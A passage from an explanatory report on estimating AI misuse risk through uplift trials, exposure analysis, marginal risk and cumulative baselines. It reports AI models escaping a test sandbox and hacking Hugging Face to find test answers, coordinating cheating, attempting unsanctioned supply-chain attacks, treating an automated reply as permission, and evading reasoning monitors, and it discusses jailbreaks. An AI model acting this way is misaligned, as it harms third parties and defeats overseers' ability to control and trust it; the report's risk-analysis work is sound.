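| Some training | 20% | 35% | 15 points | 20% | 70% |

The average uplift in the trial is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 15 = 3.8 percentage points. Among the people likely to make an attempt, it is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 15 = 10.8 points, nearly three times as much, even though the model is the same. If novices made 98% of the attempts instead, the average would be about 1.3 points.

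Reweighting works only for types of people who were in the trial. Active Site excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant practice, so its results can't be reweighted to estimate uplift for trained biologists. People also have to be grouped by whatever makes uplift differ, such as patience or skill with AI. Active Site found no significant evidence that prior experience in biology or with AI changed how much AI helped participants grow cells, but the subgroups were too small to show that the benefit was the same for everyone.

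The shares of likely attempts are harder to find than the uplift figures. Nobody has a survey of would-be attackers, so an evaluator has to take the shares from past plots or expert opinion and report how much the answer changes when the shares change.

### Are novices the wrong group to study?

Some critics of the Active Site trial think it tested the wrong people. Experts know which questions to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong, so they will benefit from a better model before novices do. If developers wait until a novice succeeds, the model may already have been helping more dangerous people for years. Past attacks offer some support for this view. Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in the sciences, and US investigators blamed the anthrax letters of 2001 on a senior biodefence researcher. SecureBio also expects that the first people to cause such harm with AI will be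 those who were almost capable of it already.

Studies of written tasks weakly support the same conclusion. In OpenAI's 2024 study, the biologists' accuracy rose more than three times as much as the students', and people with doctorates made large gains in Anthropic's trials. None of these studies tested laboratory work, and there appears to be no published laboratory trial with experts. Experts also differ more from one another than novices do, which makes two groups of them harder to compare. A trial can address this by having each expert do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, in random order, and comparing each person's two results.

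The best reason to study novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose a country has 300 million people, 200,000 of whom have doctorates in biology, and one person in a million would try to cause mass deaths. The expected number of attackers is then 300 in the whole population, but only 0.2 among the biologists. If a model raised the biologists' chance of success by 15 percentage points, the expected number of extra successes would be 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. Raising the chance of success for all 300 by 0.01 percentage points would have the same effect.

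This calculation assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to attempt an attack, and that all 300 would get as far as trying, which past cases make doubtful. If novices matter mainly because of their numbers, then even an uplift of one in 10,000 matters, and no trial of 153 people, or even 15,000, could detect it. A null result in a novice trial therefore can't rule out an uplift large enough to matter.

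People with a biology degree and some laboratory experience who lack one or two particular skills fall between the two groups. They far outnumber experts, are much closer to success than novices, and could plausibly get the missing skills from a model. They also fit the wording of the thresholds better than Active Site's participants do, since OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 both refer to people with a basic technical background. A trial could recruit them at any large university.

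## Analysing who can reach the capability in a given release

An uplift study measures how much a model helps someone who has access to it. Exposure analysis estimates who would get that access in a given release, and how much use they could make of it. For the hospital claim, it would estimate how many criminal groups could use the new model's hacking ability through the public service, and how often.

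### Questions from exposure science

Exposure scientists study how people come into contact with harmful substances. They ask where a substance comes from, how it travels, who comes into contact with it, how much those people take in and for how long. An analyst can adapt these five questions to a model.

| Question | A contaminated well | An AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A leaking drum | The model version with the dangerous capability |
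| Route | Groundwater, then the tap | A website, a programming interface, a customer's account or a downloaded copy |
| Contact | Households that drink the water | People who get useful help with a dangerous request, or agents with the means to act |
| Amount | Litres drunk and the concentration in each | Number of attempts and the computing budget for each |
| Duration | Years of drinking | Time until the developer notices and cuts off access |

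The amount and duration of use matter especially for hacking, where a single attempt can take many hours. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to take control of the network, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. Someone with $1,000 could pay for five typical runs of the newer model or two of the older one. These costs would hardly deter a criminal gang, but a 15-hour attack run through the developer's public service would give the developer plenty of time to notice it.

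### A chain of shares

For misuse by people, exposure can be written as a product of four quantities:

E = N × a × s × m

Here E is the number of attempts per year that use the dangerous capability, and N is the number of actors who intend the harm. The term a is the share of these actors who get access to the model, s is the share of those with access whose requests get through the safeguards, and m is the number of attempts each remaining actor makes.

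| Quantity | Possible evidence | Measured or guessed |
|---|---|---|
| N, actors with intent | Past plots, arrests, expert opinion | Guessed |
| a, share with access | Customer records, fake applications that test the vetting | Partly measured for a service, guessed for theft |
| s, share who get past the safeguards | Testers' attempts to defeat refusals and filters | Measured, but only for the attacks testers try |
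| m, attempts per actor | Cost of an attempt, time until the developer closes an account | Cost measured, persistence guessed |

Each share applies only to the actors left after the previous step. Gangs that can get past an identity check are probably also better than average at getting around refusals, so a value of s measured on typical users would be too low for them.

Developers can measure s better than the other quantities, but the results are easy to misread. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%, in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The 8.5% of requests that Astra didn't refuse is not an estimate of s, which is a share of actors. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

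The true share could be lower, because the public service has filters in addition to the model's own refusals and OpenAI can close an account before the tenth try. It could also be higher if someone finds a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request and that other people can copy. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement from December 2025, reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, but that they could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

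Needing several hours of expert work would deter a bored teenager but not an organised gang. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, similarly says of biological weapons that a model's safeguards might stop a lone actor but won't by themselves slow down a sophisticated state programme. An estimate of s therefore means little unless it is tied to a particular actor.

N, the number of would-be attackers, is the least certain quantity, but it matters less when an analyst compares two configurations of the same model. If the same people would want to attack hospitals in either case, N cancels out of the ratio, so the analyst could conclude that one configuration would allow ten times as many attempts as the other without knowing N. N does not cancel if wider access encourages more people to try, and Guerra lists motivation among the ways a model might contribute to an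 attack. To estimate the added harm itself, the analyst still needs both N and the uplift.

### Four configurations of one model

The table follows a gang that wants to use the same model against a hospital in each of four configurations.

| | Internal use | Vetted access | Public service with safeguards | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Staff and the developer's own agents | Approved organisations and researchers | Anyone with an account | Anyone |
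| How the gang gets in | Recruits an insider or breaks in | Deceives the vetters or takes over a customer's account | Signs up and gets around the safeguards | Downloads a copy and removes the safeguards |
| Refusals and filters | Often reduced | Relaxed for approved work | Fully on | Removable |
| What the developer can monitor | Its own systems | Customers' use | Accounts and requests | Nothing after the download |
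| Can the developer withdraw access? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Anthropic gave only vetted organisations access to Claude Mythos. Zhang reports that the company withheld the model from the public because of concerns about hacking, and planned to provide restricted access through Project Glasswing. CSIS mentions Glasswing among recent efforts to use AI to find and repair software flaws. A gang that can't sign up has to use an approved organisation's access, so the risk depends partly on how well those organisations protect their accounts. One careless customer could let the gang use the model with fewer restrictions than a public user would face.

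OpenAI gave different users different levels of access to GPT-6 Astra. The public version combines refusals trained into the model, filters across the service and later checks for abuse. For accounts OpenAI considers higher risk, the model refuses a wider range of hacking requests and the monitoring considers more context. Testers approved for advanced security work face fewer restrictions, and OpenAI planned to extend such access through Daybreak Blue. The hospital gang would face the standard public safeguards with a new account, stricter ones if OpenAI flagged the account as higher risk, and fewer if it took over a tester's account. An exposure estimate for Astra would have to treat these cases separately.

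Guerra argues for managed access rather than blanket prohibitions, with a precise definition of who counts as a legitimate user. She cites the rules for human genome data, which allow research without making the data available to everyone. The definition matters because if vetting wrongly excludes a hospital's security team, fewer people can reach the capability but the danger is no lower.

Open weights remove most of the barriers. In 2026 Guerra's team evaluated several open-weight models and found their capabilities comparable to those of leading closed models. Guerra described removing their safeguards as "pretty trivial and low-cost" and considers it within reach of many capable actors. For those actors, both a and s are close to 1. The gang may not need its own hardware, because others can host and redistribute a model once its weights are public, as Zhang notes. The developer can no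 longer limit m, because it has no account to close.

High exposure alone does not make an attack likely because, as Guerra notes, an attacker would still have to obtain materials, then build, test and release a biological weapon. But publishing the weights is the only one of the four choices the developer cannot reverse.

### Agents and harm during testing

When a model acts as an agent and causes harm that nobody requested, its exposure consists of its permissions, tools and network access. The chain of shares then starts with jobs instead of people:

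harmful actions = J × u × d

where J is the number of jobs that give the agent the means to do the harm, u is the rate at which it attempts the harm and d is the share of attempts that nobody stops in time. An agent that can read a hospital's maintenance manual but can't connect to its network adds nothing to J for a break-in, however capable it is.

J includes jobs during training and testing. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models' hacking ability in an isolated environment. According to CSIS, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw, gained internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were looking for the solutions to their test. No customer was involved, so an analysis that counted only malicious users would have put exposure at zero.

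OpenAI tested the safeguards on its public products after the incident and concluded that they would have prevented it. If so, the configuration with no outside users posed a greater risk of this kind of harm than the public service did, though the only evidence for this is OpenAI's own assessment.

There were also warning signs weeks before the attack. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, models given tasks that were accidentally impossible used shared infrastructure to coordinate cheating. OpenAI patched the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the agents recreated their communication channel, which they later used in the attack.

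The incident also showed that safeguards can hinder defenders. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Hugging Face ran into guardrails when it tried to use leading US models to analyse the attack, and turned instead to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

Agents can gain network access without escaping. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models got into three organisations' systems after a configuration error left a test environment connected to the internet. AISI gave its agents internet access deliberately, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out, and switched off the filters meant to block hacking. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and reports that in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions in total, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

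In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software that others rely on, which is known as a supply-chain attack. Restricting who could use Mythos did not prevent this, because the model itself attempted the attack while an approved tester was using it.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the tests had "reduced safeguards, under conditions that do not reflect ordinary use". That is a good reason not to treat ten runs in 122 as the rate for a public product. But Mythos 5 targeted real people, and a risk assessment limited to ordinary use would have missed them. AISI ran its later Zero Energy tests with the internet off.

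### Matching the test to the release

After the July incidents, AISI built a simulation to measure how often models would attempt supply-chain attacks that nobody had asked for. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers tested Astra before its public release. They ran 100 scenarios five times each. In each scenario, the model had a hard security challenge, earlier attempts had failed and the internet appeared to be available. Other AI models simulated the tools, websites and software maintainers, so Astra could not reach any real system.

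In a typical attack, Astra found an open-source project that part of its target used, wrote malicious code and created a false identity to submit it to the project's maintainer. Sometimes it made harmless contributions first. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

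AISI measured the 29.2% with Astra's hacking classifiers switched off. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) explains that this let the institute measure what the model attempts when nothing intervenes. In the notation above, the result estimates u for a narrow type of job. It does not estimate d, or how many of the jobs people give Astra resemble these. Several conditions would differ in a public release.

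| Condition | In the simulation | In a public release | Likely effect of the difference on completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Off | On | Fewer |
| Type of job | Security challenges chosen to bring out the behaviour | Mostly other work | Fewer |
| Instructions | Some listed only what was in scope | Vary by user | Either |
| Realism | Astra sometimes suspected a simulation | Real systems | Unknown |
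| Length of run | Some runs ended before the attack was complete | Can be longer | More |

Souly and colleagues repeated the ten scenarios that had most often triggered the behaviour, adding a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. This addition reduced completed attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Help Net Security's phrase "despite being told not to" describes those four runs better than the headline rate, because the original instructions listed the permitted networks but did not say that everything else was out of scope.

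Having a person present might also matter. In the same ten scenarios with the original instructions, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it treated as permission in 44% of runs. A person who answered "no" might have stopped some of these attacks, though the experiment didn't test this. In the released product, OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions can pause a task in ChatGPT or Codex for the user to review, while a task run through the programming interface stops. The same model could therefore have a different d on each route.

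Simulation awareness is harder to correct for. Astra sometimes justified an attack by citing signs that its environment was not real. It might have behaved better with real targets, but it also attacked targets it had earlier called probably real. Souly and colleagues can't say how much of Astra's higher rate came from simulation awareness.

The two models ranked the other way round in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI set up decoy targets around a hacking challenge to see whether models would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI had based this test on the Hugging Face incident, whereas AISI tested for attacks on outside software projects. A model may avoid one forbidden route and still take another, so a test matched to a release has to cover the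 kinds of harm the agent's tools would allow, as well as use the correct safeguards.

Zero Energy raises the same problem about malicious users. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. But AISI had disabled the safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

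AISI notes that a real attacker would also have to deal with the model's safeguards and monitoring, first get into the network, and avoid detection. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, writes that these barriers may not meaningfully stop an attack. The test can't settle that, because AISI disabled or left out most of these barriers. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reports in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* that OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released one had stricter safeguards. For the hospital gang, these results are strong evidence of capability, but they don't estimate how often the gang would succeed through the public service.

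A test with safeguards off does match an open-weight release, because the gang could remove the safeguards itself.

### Publishing results before and after safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should publish results both with and without safeguards, because the two measure different things. The result without safeguards indicates what an attacker could do after getting around them, and the result with safeguards indicates how well they work. If a developer publishes only the result with safeguards, a reader can't tell whether the model gave no dangerous help because it refused or because it lacked the capability.

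The researchers illustrated the argument with four models from 2024. GPT-4o and o1, both from OpenAI, answered 70% to 75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. When the researchers turned the questions into dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with 50% of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. A capability score alone would have put the two in the same category. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also complied with fewer than 15%, but it answered only 55% of the chemistry questions correctly, so its safeguards had less capability to restrict.

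The comparison has limits. Bowen and colleagues had no access to the models without safeguards, so they used harmless questions as a substitute. They chose their cutoffs, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, as illustrations. A model that complies can still give a wrong answer, and the compliance rate depends on how hard the user tries to get around a refusal.

AISI's simulation shows the limits of having only one result. Souly and colleagues think OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour, but they did not measure how much. The amount matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to let an agent work unattended. Stopping 90% of the completed attacks would have cut the rate from 29.2% to about 2.9%, and stopping 99% would have cut it to about 0.3%.

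A single pair of results wouldn't be enough for a model such as Astra, whose safeguards depend on the account and the route. A useful report would give a result for each configuration the developer offers and state how much time and skill the testers used to get around the safeguards. A developer could reasonably keep the successful methods private, because publishing them would raise s.

Bowen and colleagues also want government institutes to have access to models without safeguards, under strict security. AISI had such access in July 2026, and its experience shows why the security matters. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that AISI has since strengthened its testing systems and added monitoring.

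### What exposure analysis misses

An exposure analysis usually describes the release the developer intends. If someone steals the weights, the theft is in effect an open-weight release to the thief. The thief can remove refusals and run the model without monitoring, so the measured value of s no longer applies. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's restrictions on Astra include stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, the saved copies of a model's weights. An analyst can treat theft as a separate route with its own probability, but that probability is largely a guess. The analyst also has to consider who could steal the weights, because a state intelligence service able to do so may gain less from them than a gang would.

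Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, can restore abilities that a developer tried to leave out. AISI assessed open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material from the training data. The filtering worked, but AISI found that fine-tuning could undo its effects. An evaluator who tests a model only as released could therefore underestimate the capabilities attackers will eventually have.

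New tools can have the same effect without changing the model. AISI expects that better supporting software, larger budgets or a human directing the agent could improve the Zero Energy results. A new connection to email or a company network can also give an agent permissions that the original analysis did not cover. Often a customer, rather than the developer, grants this connection and so changes the exposure.

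Monitoring can also become less effective as models improve. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade monitors that check their written reasoning, mostly in tests that told them to try. It also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions overall. Breaking fewer restrictions lowers u, but being able to evade monitors may raise d. A monitor that caught 95% of one model's attempts may catch a smaller share of its successor's.

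CSIS recommends that agencies buying advanced AI systems require a new assessment after material changes in a model's performance. A new assessment comes too late once a model's weights are published, so the developer needs to allow for likely improvements in tools and fine-tuning before release.

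## Comparing a release with what is already available

Some of the people who could reach a dangerous capability through a new release could get nearly the same help elsewhere. Marginal risk takes this into account. To estimate it, an analyst compares two futures. In one the developer releases the model. In the other the developer withholds it and everything else goes ahead, including other companies' launches:

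marginal risk = R(release, everything else) − R(no release, everything else)

Here R is the expected harm over a stated period. If criminals would break into 100 hospitals next year with the release and 97 without it, the release adds three break-ins, however capable the model is. Marginal risk, unlike uplift, also depends on how many people try and how well hospitals defend themselves.

### The six-step framework

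Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, brought this idea into the debate about AI releases. They wanted to know what models with downloadable weights add to the risk from closed models and older technologies such as web search. They adapted threat modelling, a method from computer security, into six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including the actors, their resources and how they would carry out the misuse.
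2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add, given those risks and defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition, including by using AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Six of the seven earlier studies checked against these steps were incomplete. On their own, those six could not show that open models had increased the risk, though being incomplete did not make them wrong.

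Kapoor and colleagues then assessed two cases themselves. They found considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person, non-experts could then easily use the fine-tuned model, and many such models run on a phone. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the same models. They made this second judgment in February 2024, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. An analyst would have to repeat the assessment for models that, like GPT-6 Astra, can write working attacks on hardened browsers.

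Others adopted the approach. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, restated the six steps within months. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) uses marginal risk to help decide which dangers a safety framework should cover. A danger is included only if the model is more than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute rather than relative terms.

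### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tested the larger one before release. The researchers simulated an attacker with machine learning expertise and a seven-figure computing budget. They trained the model to stop refusing, then trained it further on biology tasks with web browsing, and separately on hacking challenges.

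Their open baselines were three models that anyone could download, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They also used Perplexity Deep Research to estimate what browsing might add to DeepSeek's model. Their closed baseline was OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below its High level. For biology, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to approximate what an attacker could extract with jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts.

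| Baseline and tests | Result for the fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| o3, OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on practical know-how, worse on the other three |
| o3, four tests run with SecureBio | Similar on average |
| DeepSeek R1 with browsing, the same SecureBio tests | About 3 to 5 points better |
| Open models, OpenAI's biology tests | Level with the best on two tests, slightly better on one, significantly better on one |
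| o3, hacking challenges | Worse at every level tested |

Every model scored zero on simulated networks unless it received hints. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model matched or nearly matched the score gpt-oss got before the extra training and without browsing.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. They considered the marginal risk small and the results noisy. They did not fine-tune the rival open models, so those models' scores understate what an attacker could get from them, and gpt-oss appears to add more than it does. But they also used o3 without refusals, which understates how much gpt-oss adds for an attacker whom o3's safeguards would have stopped.

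The study compared test scores and did not measure uplift. Wallace and colleagues note that these scores omit other differences that matter to an attacker, such as how easy a model is to run or how often it makes things up. They leave the final judgement about risk to OpenAI's wider process under its Preparedness Framework, which also considers threat models and available safeguards.

The baseline also changed during the research. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after the SecureBio analysis was complete, so those tests included neither model.

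### How the answer changes with the baseline

Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a model with which 9% of criminal gangs would get into a hospital's network. The internet alone gets 2% of them in, and older open models get 4% in. A stronger closed model would get 12% in, but only gangs that defeat its safeguards can use it. If each gang uses the best tool it can reach, the release adds the following:

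| Already available | Success without the release | Success with it | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 2% | 9% | 7 points |
| Internet and older open models | 4% | 9% | 5 points |
| These, plus the closed model with safeguards that stop half the gangs | 8% | 10.5% | 2.5 points |
| These, plus the closed model with safeguards that stop nobody | 12% | 12% | None |

In the third row, the release helps only the half of the gangs that the closed model's safeguards stop. If the closed model's developer improved the safeguards to stop 90% of gangs, the open release would add 4.5 points instead of 2.5, even though the open model had not changed. The better developers protect their closed models, the more an equally or slightly less capable open model adds. The comparison with o3 in OpenAI's study resembles the last row, because it assumes that attackers can use the closed model's full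 capabilities.

The risk a release adds also depends on how soon someone else would publish an equivalent model. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. An older Epoch estimate, which Zhang cites, put the gap at six months to a year. Suppose a developer withholds an open model that would add 30 hospital break-ins a year, and someone else publishes an equivalent four months later. Withholding the model prevents about ten break-ins, because the gangs get the same help after four months.

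The estimated four-month gap is in general ability and may not hold for hacking or virology. It would also widen if all the leading open developers held back new models. A single developer can reasonably take the others' releases as given, but a government setting rules for all of them has to consider how those rules would change what they release.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, recommends the most intensive testing and outside audits for open models that exceed the best current closed models, standard tests for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below. This directs effort to the releases likely to add most to what is already available. But a developer could move a model into a lighter category by waiting for closed models to improve, even if the model would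 help an attacker as much as before.

### Many small additions

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines without modern AI from those that include the most dangerous models already available. Developers are inconsistent about which they use. If they all move to the second kind, each new model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

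Suppose the yearly chance of some disaster is 1%, and each of ten releases raises the existing risk by 10%. After the tenth, the chance is

1% × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6%

A rule that allows each release to add 10% would approve all ten, and nobody would ever have decided that a risk 2.6 times as high was acceptable. More accurate testing would not prevent this. Even if the developers measure every step perfectly, the steps add up to the whole rise:

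R₁₀ − R₀ = (R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (R₁₀ − R₉)

Absolute limits slow the growth without stopping it. If each release may add 0.1 percentage points, ten releases can still double the risk.

The main objection to judging each release only against the last is that small increases in risk can add up. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of exponential growth in total risk, and particularly opposes letting a developer compare an open release with its own previous one. In the gpt-oss paper, Wallace and colleagues raise the same concern that a series of open models could reach the High or Critical level without any single large step.

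A fixed baseline would show the accumulated rise. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts by estimating the harm people would cause without language models, using historical frequencies and case studies, and then estimates what the models add. By the tenth release in the example, the risk is 160% above such a baseline. But it would still be 160% above after an eleventh release that added nothing, so the developer can't use this figure to judge whether withholding that release would help. A developer therefore needs to compare a release with what is already available when deciding whether to withhold it, and with a fixed baseline to track the total rise in risk.

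**A cumulative budget** would set a ceiling on that total. If the public would tolerate a rise from 1% to 1.5%, four of the ten releases would fit and the fifth would raise the risk to 1.6%. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a risk budget for the components of a single AI system. Someone would have to extend the idea to successive releases and decide who gets to use the budget. If the first four developers to launch used it up, the fifth would have to wait even if its model were more useful, and every developer would have a reason to rush.

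**Joint limits across developers** address a problem that no company can solve with its own risk budget. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be a sizeable fraction of the total. It can be smaller when several developers could each cause the same disaster. Suppose each of three developers has an independent 50% chance of causing it. The chance that at least one does is 87.5%, which would fall to 75% if one withdrew. Each developer's marginal risk is 12.5 percentage points, and the three marginal risks add up to only 37.5 of the 87.5 points. Each developer can then truthfully report that it adds a modest amount of risk, even though the group makes disaster likely.

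A joint limit needs a shared measure of risk and some way to check compliance, and it does not bind developers who don't join. European transport regulation has a stricter rule. Its GAMAB principle (from the French for "globally at least as good") requires a new system to bring no more risk than the existing state of the art, as Ziosi and colleagues explain. None of the ten releases would pass that test. The rule is easier to apply to trains, though, because a new train usually replaces an old one, whereas people keep their copies of older open models.

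### Relaxing safeguards because a competitor has

Some companies measure their models' risk relative to competitors' models and use the comparison to determine their own safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks published by October 2025 referred to this kind of marginal risk, explicitly or implicitly.

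OpenAI's framework had the most detailed clause. It let OpenAI reduce its own requirements if another developer released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to conclude that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

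Anthropic's clause applied even if a competitor was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and it committed Anthropic to pressing for US regulation in that case. The company's 2023 policy had allowed such a step only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. Google DeepMind's clause concerned the security of model weights. Meta counted a model as critical only if the attack would not happen without that particular model. Microsoft and Amazon referred more generally to other available tools.

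The case for these clauses follows from the definition of marginal risk. If a gang can download an equally capable model with no safeguards, strict filters on a second model inconvenience honest users but hardly slow the gang. Williams and colleagues accept that this argument is intuitively reasonable. They add that companies may fear losing business to less careful rivals, although no framework gives that as a reason.

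They doubt that a company could establish the facts it would need. It would have to know that the other model had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic could not determine whether its own Claude Opus 4 had done so. It would also have to know that the other company's safeguards were weaker, but companies keep some of their safeguards secret. An error in either judgement could lead the company to lower its own safeguards without good reason.

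Even with perfect information, the argument covers only some harms. Criminals can choose whichever model is least protected, but most users don't choose a model that way, so a second poorly protected model can add to accidental harm. Suppose a chatbot with weak safeguards leads one user in 100,000 to serious accidental harm. With a million users, it harms ten people. If a rival with 100 million users copies its safeguards, the rival harms a thousand more. Models can also be more dangerous together than separately if an attacker uses each for the part of a task it does best.

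Stelling and colleagues also warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* similarly warns that companies could each behave recklessly because they expect the others to. One careless release could lead several companies to relax their safeguards at once, and each could then cite the others as justification even after the first company had repaired its own. Williams and colleagues point out that a regulator would hardly let an airline cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

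A clause that lets a developer relax safeguards because a similar model is already available is easiest to defend when that model is open, equally capable in the relevant domain and already in circulation, because nobody can recall it. The EU's Code of Practice appears to allow comparison with open models for security measures, though Williams and colleagues find its position on other safeguards less clear. If the other model runs on its developer's own servers, that developer could add filters or withdraw it at any time. In that case, any relaxation should be temporary and limited to the safeguard that the competitor has made ineffective.

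### What defenders gain

Withholding a model also withholds it from defenders, so the comparison has to include attacks that the release would prevent. Kapoor and colleagues consider AI-assisted defence in the fifth step of their framework, but say that the framework is not a complete basis for release decisions because it provides no way to weigh benefits against marginal risk.

Security teams can use models to find flaws before attackers do. With open weights, they can also adapt a model and run it on their own computers. Tse and colleagues say this speeds up the teams' response and makes them less dependent on a few closed providers. Hugging Face, for example, used an open model to analyse the July 2026 attack. But attackers need only one flaw that defenders have missed. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking that AI favours attackers, at least in the short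 term.

The net effect of a release depends heavily on how quickly attackers and defenders can use the model. Suppose a release lets criminal gangs break into hospital computer systems ten more times a month, starting on the first day. Hospitals can use the same model to find and fix flaws, which prevents 15 break-ins a month, but only after six months of work. By then the gangs have carried out 60 extra break-ins. After that, the release prevents five more break-ins a month than it causes, so it takes another year to offset those 60. If hospitals had the model six months before everyone else, the release would prevent more break-ins than it caused from the first day.

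A staged release can provide such a head start. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then widened access and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The four-month gap between closed and open models limits how long a head start a developer can provide this way. If another developer publishes an equivalent model after four months, hospitals that need six months to fix their systems will still be exposed for the last two.

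## Combining uplift and exposure into a risk estimate

A developer who knows roughly how much a model helps attackers, and how many of them could use it in a given release, can estimate the harm the release would add. For misuse, the expected harm in a year is

H = N × m × p × D

where N is the number of actors, m is the number of attempts each makes in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and D is the average damage per success. "Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, so a 1% chance of $100 million in damage counts as $1 million.

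Uplift studies usually measure only the change in p, but a model can change every factor. It might speed up an attacker's preparations, which raises m, or help a gang work out how large a ransom its victim can afford, which raises D. It might also lead people to try who otherwise never would have, which raises N. If a release raised each of the four factors by 20%, a study of success rates would show a risk ratio of only 1.2, but the expected harm would more than double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

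### A worked estimate

Suppose 200 criminal groups each make five attempts a year to break into small companies, using the tools and AI models already available. They succeed 2% of the time, and each success costs the victim $1 million on average. The baseline is

200 × 5 × 0.02 × $1 million = $20 million a year

A new model multiplies the success rate by a risk ratio RR, but only for the share e of attempts that can use its dangerous capability. If the other factors stay the same,

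added harm = H × e × (RR − 1)

With a risk ratio of 1.5, the result depends on the share as follows:

| Share of attempts that can use the capability | Attempts per year | Extra successes per year | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.1 | $0.1 million |
| 20% | 200 | 2 | $2 million |
| 80% | 800 | 8 | $8 million |

The three rows could describe vetted access, a public service and open weights. The model's test scores and uplift are the same in each, but the added harm in the last row is 80 times that in the first. The share comes from exposure analysis.

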